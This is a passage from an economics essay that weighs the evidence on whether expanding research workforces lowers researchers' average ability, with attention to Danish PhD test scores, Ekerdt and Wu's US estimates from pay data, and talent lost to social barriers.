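Selection can also be imperfect even when recruiters make no mistakes. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) model universities that give their limited PhD places to the most talented applicants. Many talented people never apply, either because they dislike research or because their families are too poor to support them through a doctorate. Extra places still go to less talented applicants than the existing places do, and Akcigit and colleagues report the same pattern from Denmark's PhD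 expansion.

### When only the best result matters

If progress depends on the single best researcher, that person's ability matters, not the group's average. Suppose recruits are drawn at random from a Pareto distribution. The best of N recruits typically has an ability that about one person in N exceeds, which is N^(1/θ) by the cutoff formula. Doubling the group leaves its expected average unchanged but raises the expected ability of its best member by about 41% if θ is 2, and by about 26% if θ is 3.

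If selection were perfect, the first intake would already include the best researcher in the country, so further recruits would lower the average and leave the best unchanged. Real selection is somewhere between perfect and random, so an expansion will usually lower the average while improving the chance of finding someone exceptional.

One correct proof of a theorem is enough, and nobody is worse off because a hundred others failed to find it. Suppose ten strong mathematicians each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Adding ten weaker colleagues, each with an independent 2% chance, lowers the average chance per person from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of a solution to 72%.

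This gain depends on the newcomers not getting in the way. If the strong mathematicians spend a quarter of their time supervising and checking the others' work, and each one's chance of solving the problem falls to 7.5%, the overall chance of a solution drops to about 63%, lower than before the expansion. Competition for scarce equipment can have the same effect, as can so many mediocre papers that a good one goes unnoticed. Weak entrants do little harm when their failures have minor consequences and a correct result is easy to recognise, but they can do considerable harm when mistakes are serious or hard to detect, as in a clinical trial.

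Some newcomers help without producing breakthroughs themselves. Machlup expected that beyond some point higher pay would attract hardly any more inventors, only assistants who take over routine work from the leading people. He thought thousands of hours of such help might free up only hundreds of hours for real invention. That would still be a gain, even though average ability across the whole staff would fall.

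### When people choose their own occupation

So far we have assumed that employers recruit researchers from the top of a list ranked by ability. In the Roy model, people choose their own occupations, and higher research pay attracted both Ben, who lowered researchers' average ability, and Carla, who raised it.

Let r be the logarithm of a person's ability in research and h the logarithm of their ability in their best alternative occupation. Someone with a high r − h has a *comparative advantage* in research. People enter research if r − h is above some threshold, and an increase in research pay lowers that threshold. The people who enter because of the increase therefore have a smaller comparative advantage than existing researchers. Whether they are also worse at research in absolute terms depends on whether people with a higher r − h tend to have a higher r.

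If both logarithms follow bell curves, the answer turns on the covariance of r and r − h. Let σ_r and σ_h be the spreads of the two abilities and ρ the correlation between them. The covariance is σ_r² − ρσ_rσ_h, so growth dilutes research when

σ_r > ρσ_h.

If ability varies equally in the two occupations, the condition holds unless the two abilities are perfectly correlated. It fails when ability varies much more in the alternative occupation and both occupations require similar talents. Suppose the log of ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 in research and 1 in finance, with a correlation of 0.8. The most talented people then earn so much more in finance that few of them do research. As research grows from 1% to 2% of the population, it draws in people like Carla, and researchers' average ability *rises* from 0.61 to 0.64 times that of the median person.

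That last number is also a reason to think the case is unusual, because it implies a research profession whose members are worse at research than most of the population. A narrower version is easier to believe, in which a field such as statistics loses its best graduates to banks and gets some back when it raises pay.

Selection by comparative advantage works like selection by an imperfect recruiter's noisy score. If the two abilities are unrelated and equally spread, the correlation between r and r − h is about 0.71. With a log standard deviation of 1, expanding the research workforce from 1% to 2% of the population lowers its average ability from 8.7 to 7.3 times the median. This is a smaller fall than under perfect selection, because research never had all of the best people, many of whom were even better at something else.

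People weigh how much they enjoy the work as well as pay and talent. Machlup cites a survey of 710 inventors in which 193 gave love of inventing as a motive, 189 a desire to improve things, and 167 financial gain. He argued that people generally like doing what they are good at, so those who would enter research only for more money are probably less suited to it than those who are strongly drawn to it. If so, differences in how much people enjoy research strengthen the link between entering late and being less able.

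Machlup also saw two exceptions. Companies had hired university scientists who went on to out-invent experienced industrial researchers, though he noted that many of them had already been doing research, so hiring them added little to the total amount being done. The second exception was students, who choose a subject before they know what they are good at. A teenager who prefers law may have more aptitude for chemistry. Better pay for chemists could attract such students without lowering the standard, but only up to a point, because Machlup thought training alone could not produce as much inventive talent as desired.

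How a government funds an expansion can also change who enters research. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, adding PhD places means accepting applicants whom universities would previously have rejected. Subsidising students from poor families brings in talented people who could not afford to apply, and if the number of places stays the same, they displace the weakest students who could afford it.

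## Whether larger PhD cohorts are measurably weaker

Between 2002 and 2012, Denmark doubled the number of people starting a PhD each year. Most Danish men take an aptitude test for military service at 18. Akcigit and colleagues matched these test results to PhD records to measure male students' ability before they did any research. This avoids most of the problems with judging researchers by their papers or citations.

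### Test scores during Denmark's expansion

Danish universities took in about 1,200 PhD students a year until 2002, when the government told them to aim for 2,400, particularly in science, technology, medicine and computing. They reached about that number in 2012. The government also increased university funding and introduced subsidies for business research and for some PhD students.

Before the expansion, the average PhD student with a test score was at the 83rd percentile. A linear fit for 2001 to 2012 shows this average falling by 0.59 percentile points a year (standard error 0.13), or about six points over a decade. A fit for 1996 to 2003 shows it rising by 0.32 points a year, but the standard error is 0.49, so there was no clear trend before the expansion.

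If the students who would have enrolled anyway still averaged the 83rd percentile, the additional students must have averaged the 71st to bring the doubled intake down to the 77th. On the usual IQ scale, the 83rd percentile is about 114 and the 71st about 108. The additional students were weaker than the other PhD students, but still well above the average Danish man.

The contrast between the two periods is less certain than it looks. The 95% margin of error for the earlier slope is wide enough to just include a fall of 0.59 points a year. The trend lines are also fitted to three-year moving averages, in which neighbouring points share most of their data, and this can overstate how certain a trend is. However, Akcigit and colleagues also find a break in the trend in further statistical tests.

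As with the American test scores, the fall in IQ could overstate or understate the loss of research ability. But IQ does give some indication of that ability, because among Danes with the same education, those with higher scores were more likely to hold a patent.

### The gap in the early scores

A more serious problem is that the test records start in 1995. A man who took the test at 18 that year was 23 in 2000 and 25 in 2002. Danes normally start a PhD after a two-year master's degree, so few start before their mid-twenties. Hardly any ordinary PhD student in the late 1990s could therefore have had a score in the data. The students who did have scores must have started very young or taken the test late. By 2007 the scores covered students up to about age 30.

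People who start a PhD unusually young may well be more able than those who start later. If so, the average score would have fallen as older entrants came into the data, even if the ability of PhD students had not changed. The first men with scores reached the usual starting age at about the time the expansion began, so a test for a break in the trend can't tell whether the expansion or the changing mix of ages caused the fall.

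Akcigit and colleagues do not raise this problem in their description of the data. Comparing only students who started at the same age, such as 25, would remove most of it. Missing scores are also less likely to explain the later part of the decline, because by then the records covered most of the usual starting ages.

The size of the fall is another reason for caution. If universities ranked everyone in the country by a score that correlates at 0.48 with IQ and admitted the top 1%, their students would average about the 83rd percentile in IQ, as in Denmark. Admitting the top 2% instead would lower the average only to about the 81st. The actual fall was about three times as large. Universities may have lowered their standards more in the fields that grew fastest, or able graduates may have found better jobs elsewhere. But a fall this large would also be expected if real dilution and a change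 in who had scores both lowered the average.

The test records do not cover women or people who moved to Denmark as adults. If many of the extra places went to these groups, the number of Danish men starting a PhD grew by less than the total, and the average for the whole intake may have changed differently from the average for Danish men.

Patents provide a check that does not depend on the test. Akcigit and colleagues report that the larger cohorts produced more innovation in total but less per person. Dilution would produce such a decline per person, while the rise in the total suggests that the marginal entrants contributed something. But the decline has other possible causes. The expansion may have changed the mix of subjects, and researchers in some fields patent far more than those in others. Recent cohorts also had less time to patent, because the study's data end in 2013. Someone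 who enrolled in 2010 could have had only three years, compared with eleven for someone who enrolled in 2002. A fair comparison has to count patents over the same number of years for everyone.

### Subsidies first, extra places last

Akcigit and colleagues also used their model to compare ways of spending public money on research. In the model, universities give a fixed number of PhD places to the most talented applicants, and researchers produce ideas in proportion to their talent.

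The table shows the long-run effect of spending about 0.25% of GDP on each of three policies.

| Policy | Increase in innovation | Average IQ percentile of PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 83 |
| Subsidies towards the cost of a PhD | 9.6% | 87 |
| Research subsidies | 6.4% | 84 |
| Extra PhD places | 3.8% | 78 |

Subsidies for students do best because they raise the quality of entrants without increasing their number. Research subsidies pay for equipment and raise researchers' incomes, which attracts some able people who would have chosen other work.

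In the model, the best mix of policies depends on the budget. Below 0.6% of GDP, all the money goes to student subsidies. Between 0.6% and 1.2%, some goes to research subsidies, and above 1.2%, some also goes to new places. With a budget of 2% of GDP, new places get 19% of the money. Research subsidies have the largest effect at first because existing researchers can buy equipment straight away, but student subsidies overtake them after about nine years.

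This ordering depends on how many talented people want to do a PhD but can't afford one. In the model, they make up 2% of the population, twice the number of researchers. That figure is inferred from data on incomes and IQ, not from a count of people deterred by the cost. Danish PhD students earn about 74% as much as comparable people in other work, which is a real sacrifice but perhaps an affordable one. Among men in the top 1% for IQ whose fathers were in the richest 5%, about 90% never started a PhD, so most very able people stay out for reasons other than money. In the model, the student subsidies would achieve nothing if everyone could afford a PhD.

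The model reproduces the six-point fall in IQ, although Akcigit and colleagues did not use the fall to set its parameters. That counts in the model's favour, but its mechanism is doubtful. In the model, nobody below about the 66th percentile of talent gets a place, and everyone above it is equally likely to enrol. In the data, the chance of starting a PhD rises steadily with IQ, from about 0.5% for a man of median IQ to 6 or 7% at the very top. With the model's sharp cutoff, doubling the places and changing nothing else would lower the average to the 66th percentile, so the subsidies have to offset much of that fall. With a more gradual relationship between IQ and enrolment, the fall to offset would have been much smaller.

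The model therefore probably understates both the ability of the marginal PhD student and the value of extra places. It also starts from an average of 83, which the gap in the early scores may have inflated. The advice to help able students who can't afford a PhD before adding places is still sensible wherever there are many such students, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### Why output is hard to compare between cohorts

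Few countries have test scores for their researchers, so most studies have to compare what different cohorts produce. This runs into a problem that more data cannot solve. A researcher's starting year, the current year and the researcher's experience are tied together:

current year = starting year + experience.

Suppose researchers produce 2% more with each year of experience, and every cohort is as good as the last. Alternatively, suppose experience makes no difference, better equipment raises everyone's output by 2% a year, and each cohort is 2% worse than the one before. Both accounts predict the same output for every researcher in every year, even though only the second involves dilution.

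If the yearly effects of cohort, calendar year and experience are a, b and c, then a + k, b − k and c + k fit the data equally well for any number k. To choose between them, a researcher has to assume something about one of the three effects. For example, a researcher could assume that experience stops mattering after 15 years and compare only people past that point.

A sudden change is easier to detect than a steady trend. If cohorts start getting worse faster just as an expansion begins, the change in trend is visible whatever the value of k. Denmark's rapid expansion is therefore much more useful than a slow expansion over half a century.

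To deal with this problem, the biomedical study *Publish or Perish* first removes the average differences between years and between subfields, then looks at how the remainder changes over each scientist's career. The study acknowledges that the first step may attribute to the calendar year some changes that come from ageing. That step would also hide part of any dilution. If the whole field got weaker over time, the average for later years would fall, and the adjustment would remove that decline.

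Citations are also hard to compare across cohorts because they take time to accumulate. The study's citation records end in May 2014, so a 1980 article had about 34 years to collect citations and a 2009 article had about five. Counting only citations from the first five years after publication would remove this difference. But a growing field produces more papers that can cite earlier ones, so a recent article may collect more citations in five years than an equally good one did in the 1980s. Unless citation counts are corrected for this growth, they can make later cohorts look better than they are.

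A longer education has the opposite effect. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before reaching the frontier, which economists call the burden of knowledge. If new researchers need two more years of study than their predecessors did, they will have produced less five years into their careers, even if they are just as able and will eventually catch up. An aptitude test at 18 largely avoids this problem.

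### When weaker researchers leave

Even if an expansion brings in weaker people, they may not stay. *Publish or Perish* presents a simple model in which young scientists are a mix of high and low ability, and only the high-ability ones go on to a second stage.

Suppose a field takes on 100 people, of whom 50 can produce 10 findings each over a given period and 50 can produce 4. Their average is 7. After an expansion the field takes on 200, of whom 60 are strong and 140 weak, so the average entrant produces 5.8, or 17% less. If all the weak researchers then leave, those who remain average 10 in both cases, so the dilution is no longer visible among senior researchers. The expansion leaves the field with 60 strong researchers instead of 50, but it also means training 90 more people who later leave.

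Comparing today's young researchers with today's professors is also a poor test of whether standards have fallen, because the youngest cohort still includes the people who will soon leave in this way.

*Publish or Perish* finds that the quality of scientists' work declines over their careers, but that the exit of some scientists from research hides the early part of this decline. When the study compares all scientists at each career stage, instead of following the same individuals, citations per article rise with experience before falling. The number of papers peaks after 21 to 25 years, when scientists publish about 1.7 more papers a year than beginners do.

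Research careers have become much shorter. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, followed scientists in astronomy, ecology and robotics. It took 35 years for half of those who started in the 1960s to leave the field, but only five years by the 2010s. The share who never led a paper rose from 25% to 60%.

Faster exit would undo dilution if the weaker entrants were the ones leaving. But Milojević and colleagues found that neither the number of early papers nor the citations to them reliably predicted who would stay. This is compatible with the biomedical result, since those who stay can be somewhat more able on average even when it is hard to predict who they will be. The finding does suggest that a field that trains many people and keeps few will lose many good researchers along with the weak ones. Many leave because there are too few permanent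 jobs, and some of the best have attractive alternatives.

The lasting harm from dilution therefore depends on what a field does with its recruits. If it trains most of them for a few years and then keeps the best, the main losses from a weaker intake are money, supervisors' time and years of the recruits' own lives. A weaker intake can lower the average quality of a field's researchers for decades if recruits get permanent posts soon after they arrive.

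### Cases that point the other way

The expansion of American doctoral education in the 1960s was larger than Denmark's, so school test scores from that period would be a valuable second test. Lindsey Harmon collected such records for the US National Research Council. A blog post, *What did a high school record tell about a PhD holder* (2015), describes Harmon's 1965 report on the school aptitude and achievement of people who received doctorates between 1959 and 1962.

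The people in Harmon's report graduated before most of the growth, since the number of new American doctorates tripled between 1960 and 1970. The report can serve as a baseline, but a test of dilution would need comparable scores for people who graduated around 1970. Even if those scores showed no decline, the result would be hard to interpret, because the pool of possible students was growing too. Taubman and Wales (1975), in *Mental Ability and Higher Educational Attainment in the Twentieth Century*, note that very few Americans finished high school at the start of the century, but most of those who did went on to college. As more people finished high school, universities had more candidates to choose from and could have expanded without accepting weaker ones.

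Recent evidence from American companies looks less worrying than the Danish study. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Severe dilution should have lowered that number, other things being equal. But firms may have become more willing to patent minor inventions, and better tools could have made up for weaker researchers. The study compares firms rather than cohorts of researchers, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of recruits.

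The clearest contrary case comes from economics. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) studied nearly 10,000 people who completed economics-related PhDs between 1989 and 2023 at eight leading American universities: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They counted the papers these graduates published in 137 influential journals, mostly over the first six years after the degree. Measuring everyone at the same career stage removes the effect of experience, but it does not separate the effects of cohort and calendar year.

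Larger classes produced about as many papers per person as smaller ones, so total output rose in proportion to the number of students. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that the best way for a programme to increase its graduates' total output is to admit more students. Output per graduate had also changed little since 1989, even though the programmes had become more selective and more generous with funding. If selection at the margin worked well, greater selectivity should have raised output per graduate.

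One likely explanation is that these universities can't tell which of their strongest applicants will become good researchers. MIT admitted 27 of 895 applicants in one recent year, so it could have taken another 27 who looked almost as good on paper. Even with such selective admissions, fewer than 60% of the graduates in the study ever published in any of the 137 journals. So the next applicants on the list may well turn out as good as the last ones admitted.

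Publication counts may also hide some changes in quality. Publishing a steady number of papers is more impressive now that the leading journals are harder to get into, though less so because papers have more authors. Journals also have limited space, so if every economics department in the world doubled its intake, the graduates could not all publish as often as before in the same 137 journals, however good they were.

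The most important difference from Denmark is the scale of the expansion. A single elite university can grow by admitting people who would otherwise have gone to a rival, without changing the national pool of economists. When a whole country doubles its PhD places, many of the extra students must be people who would not otherwise have done a PhD anywhere. The economics results are good evidence that a top department could admit more students without lowering its standards, but weak evidence that a country could double its research workforce in the same way.

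## How far average ability fell as US research grew after 1960

Ekerdt and Wu's final estimate is that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Unlike Akcigit and colleagues in Denmark, they lacked test scores covering the whole period, so they inferred ability from earnings.

The estimate appears in an appendix dated July 2026. The *American Economic Review* lists the paper as forthcoming. Earlier versions gave different figures.

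| Version | Period | Fall in average ability | Long-run growth forecast, compared with one that ignores the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1960–2017 | 60% | 2.6 times as high |
| November 2024 | 1960–2017 | 49% | 1.85 times as high |
| July 2026 | 1960–2021 | 52.6% | – |

In their newest abstract, Ekerdt and Wu report "substantial upward revisions" to growth forecasts but give no multiple. They re-estimated the fall in average ability on 1,000 random resamples of their data and found a margin of error of only a few percentage points. The estimate changed by more than that between versions of the paper, so the choice of model and method affects it more than sample size does.

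### Counting researchers back to 1960

The National Survey of College Graduates asks Americans with degrees about their pay, occupation and main activity at work. Ekerdt and Wu count people as researchers if they work in science, engineering or a related occupation and their main activity is research or development. But the survey data begin in 1993, and the US census records occupations but not work activities. Ekerdt and Wu therefore take the share of researchers in each occupation from the survey and apply it to census data going back to 1960. If 40% of the graduates in an occupation do research in the survey, Ekerdt and Wu count 40% of the graduates in that occupation in the 1960 census as researchers.

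Ekerdt and Wu show in the appendix that these shares were much the same in 2003 and 2021, but nobody can check whether they were also the same in the 1960s.

The number of researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017 because there were more graduates, not because a larger share of graduates went into research. In the November 2024 version, the share of workers with a degree rose from 10.5% to 37%, while the share of graduates doing research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Researchers therefore rose from 0.6% to 1.4% of all workers. The final version counts researchers slightly differently, and its figures imply a rise from about 0.8% of all workers in 1960 to 2.2% in 2021.

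The same thing happened elsewhere. In 18 rich countries, the share of the population working as researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, but the share of graduates working as researchers fell by about a fifth.

### What rising pay inequality implies

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people with enough general ability choose to go to college. Graduates then choose between research and other work according to their comparative advantage. General ability raises pay equally in both kinds of work, but pay in each also depends on an ability specific to that work.

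The logarithm of each ability follows a bell curve. If a group includes everyone above a cutoff on a bell curve, lowering the cutoff reduces the group's average ability and increases its inequality. The variance among the top 10.5% of a bell curve is 17% of the whole population's, and among the top 37% it is 30%. The expansion of college should therefore have raised the variance of graduates' log pay, a measure of proportional inequality, by about 0.125 times the population variance of log general ability.

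In the data, this measure of pay inequality rose by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates. Dividing a rise of 0.22 by 0.125 gives a population variance of about 1.8, or a standard deviation of 1.3. This shortcut comes close to Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 1.335. At their estimate, someone one standard deviation above the median is 3.8 times as able as the median person.

With a spread that wide, the top 10.5% of people in a lognormal distribution average 12.4 times the median person's general ability, and the top 37% average 5.5 times. Expanding college from the top 10.5% to the top 37% therefore lowers average general ability among graduates, including those who become researchers, by 55%.

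### What movers' pay adds

To study the second choice, between research and other graduate work, Ekerdt and Wu followed people across two interviews. The sample included 36,889 people who were interviewed in both 2013 and 2015, and a smaller group interviewed in both 2010 and 2013. Ekerdt and Wu counted a move only if both a person's main activity and occupation had changed, to avoid counting errors in the answers as moves. About 24% of researchers had left research by the next interview, while 3.5% of other graduates had moved into it.

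The researchers who left had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. Among other graduates, those who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than those who did not. Another government survey shows the same pattern, although it covers all science and engineering jobs, not only research.

Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who move between research and other graduate work are close to the margin between the two. If so, marginal researchers are weaker than the average researcher, while marginal non-researchers are stronger than the average non-researcher. If people who were good at research tended to be bad at other graduate work, movers would instead earn less than stayers in both. The two abilities must therefore tend to go together, and research ability must vary more than ability in other work. Ekerdt and Wu estimate a correlation of 0.96, with log standard deviations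 of 0.26 in research and 0.21 in other work.

The share of graduates who went into research fell, so those who still did were the ones relatively best at it. With these values, the smaller share raised researchers' average ability by about 3%, according to the lognormal formula.

The movers are the most direct evidence that marginal researchers are weaker, but they account for none of the estimated decline. Almost all of the decline comes from the college step, where Ekerdt and Wu assume positive selection, citing earlier research on education. In the final appendix, they tested how much their estimate depends on each piece of evidence. A small change in the measured rise in pay inequality altered the estimate more than ten times as much as an equal change in the pay gap between leavers and stayers. They warn that this comparison holds only close to their own estimates.

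Combining the 55% fall with the 3% rise gives a fall of about 54%, somewhat more than the 49% in the November 2024 version, even though the calculation uses that version's parameters. The 60% in the May version may partly reflect use of the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the most able people and falls by 60% under the November parameters. However, the formula for producing knowledge uses the ordinary mean.

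### The effect on growth forecasts

In these models, the long-run growth forecast equals population growth multiplied by the past ratio of productivity growth to growth in effective research labour, and the crowding exponent cancels out.

Ekerdt and Wu give an example in which productivity grows by 1.5% a year, the number of researchers by about 2.6% and the population by 1%. If researchers' average ability has not changed, the forecast for long-run productivity growth is 1.5/2.6 of population growth, or about 0.58% a year. But a 49% fall in average ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so effective research labour grew by only about 1.4% a year. This raises the forecast to 1.08% a year, 1.85 times as high. If two otherwise identical economies grew at rates half a percentage point apart, one would be twice as rich as the other after 138 years.

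The knowledge exponent φ rises from −0.72 to 0.07 in this example. In their January 2025 slides, Ekerdt and Wu describe this as a move from "fishing out" to "standing on the shoulders of giants". In the May 2024 version, where average ability fell by 60%, they found an even larger effect, which raised forecast growth by 0.96 percentage points.

However, growth of 2.6% a year is too slow to fit their own count of researchers. It produces a 4.3-fold increase over 57 years, but their count rose sixfold, which takes 3.2% a year. With the sixfold increase, the forecast is 0.48% if the fall in ability is ignored and 0.76% if it is included, only 1.6 times as high. Using the final estimate of 52.6% instead would make it 1.7 times as high. Dilution therefore still makes a large difference to the forecast. But including the fall in ability only raises φ from about −1.1 to −0.3, which is still negative,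 so these figures do not show that past discoveries make new ones easier.

Lower average ability also leaves most of the fall in research productivity unexplained. The number of researchers rose sixfold but productivity growth did not speed up, so growth per researcher fell by about five-sixths. If average ability halved, effective research labour still rose threefold, and growth per unit of ability fell by two-thirds. Crowding, harder problems or something else must explain that remaining fall.

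### Other reasons for rising pay inequality

Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they attribute the whole rise in graduates' pay inequality to selection. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, and their model cannot explain this because it treats all non-graduates as equally able. They considered subtracting the non-graduates' rise from the graduates' rise but decided against it because researchers' pay varied much less than non-graduates' pay. This suggests that the forces affecting non-graduates' pay did not affect researchers' pay in the same way.

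Ekerdt and Wu rule out some alternative explanations in their appendix. They found a similar rise in inequality among researchers aged 35 and under, so the rise is not just a result of older researchers earning ever more from past inventions while younger ones struggle to make new ones. Almost all of the rise occurred within occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs cannot explain it. When they adjusted pay for gender, race and Hispanic origin, they found a fall in ability of 52.5%, almost the same as before.

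None of these checks rules out that employers began to pay more for the same differences in talent. The table uses the lognormal formula and the college shares for 1960 and 2017 to show what would follow if selection caused only part of the rise in inequality.

| Part of the rise due to selection | Log standard deviation of general ability | Fall in average general ability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.34 | 55% |
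| Half | 0.94 | 45% |
| A quarter | 0.67 | 36% |

This assumption affects the estimated fall less than one might expect, because going from the top tenth of a population to more than the top third lowers the average a lot even when the spread of ability is moderate. The estimate depends more on whether American colleges in 1960 enrolled the ablest tenth of the population.

The model fits researchers' pay in 1960 poorly. It implies a variance of 0.345 in log pay, but the measured variance was 0.204. Ekerdt and Wu point out that surveys cap the highest incomes and reach too few top earners, so the true variance was probably higher. If 0.204 were correct, general ability could have fallen by at most 49%, even if colleges sorted people perfectly.

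If they didn't, the limit is lower, because some people of ordinary ability would have become graduates and researchers' pay would have varied more. If general ability had a correlation of 0.9 with whatever determined who went to college, the fall could have been at most about 37%. These limits are too strict because top earners are missing, but they suggest that the final estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

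### If ability is not lognormal

The inference from pay inequality also depends on assuming a bell curve. Under a Pareto distribution, proportional inequality among the people above a cutoff is the same wherever the cutoff is. Expanding college would then lower graduates' average ability without making their pay any more unequal, so we could infer nothing about dilution from the rise in inequality. Expanding college from the top 10.5% to the top 37% would lower average ability by 47% if the tail exponent θ is 2, and by 34% if θ is 3.

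Ekerdt and Wu rejected the Pareto and similar distributions because these fix in advance the strength of selection, which they wanted to measure. They also argue that their results depend less on the assumed distribution because data on movers can reveal the distribution of ability near the margin without assuming its shape. Such data help with the choice between research and other graduate work from 2010 to 2015, but not with the choice to go to college, where nearly all of the decline arises.

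Ekerdt and Wu compare their results for the college step with those of the economists Carneiro and Lee, who estimated that the extra pay graduates earn would have been about 30% higher if graduates' average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32%. The agreement is useful support because Carneiro and Lee used a different method.

A second comparison cannot show whether the model's estimated spread of ability is right. In the model, graduates in 1960 were on average 1.93 standard deviations above non-graduates in general ability, which is within the range of 1.4 to 3.8 found in other studies. But when a sharp cutoff divides a bell curve, as it does in the model, the gap in standard deviations depends only on the share of people above the cutoff. The model would therefore have given 1.93 however wide the spread of ability was.

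### What the estimate leaves out

Ekerdt and Wu assume the distribution of ability stayed the same throughout the period, so they measure only the effect of recruiting people from lower in that distribution. Better schools or health may have raised ability across the whole population. If Americans in 2021 were on average 20% more able than those in 1960, researchers' average ability fell by 43% instead of 52.6%.

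Pay is also an imperfect measure of what researchers discover. Employers have little reason to pay researchers for benefits that go to other firms, so the pay gap between very good and average researchers may be much smaller than the gap in what they contribute. Ekerdt and Wu also find that research ability is almost the same as ability in other graduate jobs, so the halving they estimate is mostly in general ability. Research judgement may be a rarer skill that pay hardly reflects.

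### Test scores and patents

The evidence from test scores and patents does not depend on the pay model. Ekerdt and Wu show that scientists' and engineers' aptitude scores still drop between the 1979 and 1997 youth surveys when they count only people who spent more than half their working hours in science and engineering. This supports their finding that average ability fell. But the people in the earlier survey were only starting their careers around 1980, so the comparison covers only part of the period after 1960.

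Citations to inventors' early patents appear to decline steadily across cohorts. The table shows the gap between each later cohort and inventors who first patented in the 1980s.

| First patent | Difference in log citations | Percentage difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | −0.14 | −13% |
| 2000s | −0.36 | −30% |
| 2010s | −0.57 | −43% |

The gaps hardly change when Ekerdt and Wu adjust for the number of co-inventors and for different trends in each area of technology. Later cohorts also had fewer breakthrough patents, but for the 1990s cohort that gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero after the same adjustments.

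Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that experience could explain part of the decline, and the design of the comparison makes this problem worse. They include only the first ten years of each career, so inventors who started in the 1980s never appear in the same year as those who started in the 2000s. The gap between these two groups is the gap between the 1980s and 1990s cohorts plus the gap between the 1990s and 2000s cohorts. In both comparisons, the later cohort is always less experienced. If experience alone were worth about 0.2 log points each time, equally able cohorts one, two and three decades apart would show gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, close to those in the table.

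The patent data compare inventors in the same year, when the earlier cohort has more experience. Ekerdt and Wu note that average experience differs little between cohorts, at between 1.9 and 2.4 years, but this does not remove the gap within a given year. The members of the earlier cohort who were still patenting years after they started may also have been better than those who had stopped. The data are therefore compatible with a large fall in ability, but also with little or none.

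### Differences between groups

The main estimate treats American workers as a single population, although the people doing research changed a great deal. White men made up 61% of the labour force in 1960 and 32% in 2021. Ekerdt and Wu therefore divided workers by gender and race and tested an extreme assumption, that some groups produce more researchers only because their average ability is higher, not because groups are treated unequally. The estimated fall in researchers' average ability was then 53.1%, almost the same as the main estimate.

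Separating immigrants from people born in the United States made more difference. In the main model, average ability fell by 37.6% between 1970, when data on birthplace start, and 2021. Under the extreme assumption it fell by only 31.7%, because immigrants made up a growing share of researchers and their pay rose relative to American-born researchers' pay. But that assumption would put the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among American-born workers, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible. They treat the result as a limit on how much immigration could have offset the decline.

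## When expansion brings in talent that was shut out

A research workforce can grow without lowering its average ability if it lets in able people who were kept out by poverty, sex, race, nationality or lack of information. American research in 1960 employed few women or black Americans, and today many gifted children in poor countries never get the chance to become researchers. The calculations of dilution so far have mostly assumed instead that employers could choose from the whole population before research grew.

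By a rough calculation, opening research to people who had been shut out could have offset nearly half of the dilution in researchers' average ability between 1960 and 2021. White men made up 61% of the American labour force in 1960, when about 0.8% of all workers were researchers. If nobody else had been able to do research, researchers would have been 1.3% of eligible workers. By 2021, researchers were 2.2% of all workers. If the barriers had gone completely by then, the share of eligible workers doing research rose 1.7-fold, compared with 2.75-fold for all workers. Under a Pareto distribution of ability with a θ of 3, average ability then fell by 16% instead of 29%. The barriers were never absolute and some still exist, so the true offset was probably smaller.

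### Two kinds of barrier

Suppose a country has half a million men and half a million women, with the same Pareto distribution of ability and a θ of 2. It employs the top 2% of men as researchers, which is 10,000 people, but only 2,500 women. This could be because employers require women to be at least twice as able as the weakest man they would hire, or because employers treat everyone alike but three in four women, however able, never consider research. If women start to enter on the same terms as men, the country will have 20,000 researchers in either case.

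| Why there were few women | Average ability before | Average of the newcomers | Average with 20,000 researchers | Average if posts stay at 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women had to be twice as able | 17.0 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Most women never considered research | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |

When women face a higher bar, the very best of them still become researchers, so removing the bar brings in people who are weaker than the existing average. The country gets 60% more researchers but only 33% more total ability. If instead most women had never considered research, the missing women would be as able as the existing researchers, and total ability would rise by the full 60%.

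The average rises only if the number of posts grows more slowly than the pool of candidates, as in the last column. Removing the barrier still gives a higher average than ordinary growth. If the country had reached 20,000 researchers with the barrier in place, the average would have been 13.4 in the case with the higher bar and 11.2 in the case where most women never considered research.

### Inventors and mathematicians who never were

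In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), the economist Alex Bell and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as those of parents with below-median incomes. White children were three times as likely as black children, according to a summary by the research group Opportunity Insights, and only 18% of inventors were women.

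Differences in early ability explain only part of this. Children from low-income families who scored in the top 5% on maths tests in third grade (age eight or nine) were no more likely to become inventors than below-average pupils from affluent families. Bell and colleagues call the missing inventors "lost Einsteins". They found that children who grew up around inventors were more likely to invent, though for girls only women inventors made a difference.

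They also found that women and people from poor families were as rare among the inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general. If these groups had faced a higher bar, those who cleared it should have been unusually good, and so more common among the inventors of highly cited patents. The finding better fits the second row of the table, in which people never consider the career and the field loses some of the very best. But it is not conclusive, because these groups may also get less money and recognition after becoming inventors, which would hide any advantage in ability.

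Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, are a more direct measure of exceptional talent in mathematics. Contestants attempt six problems for up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations.

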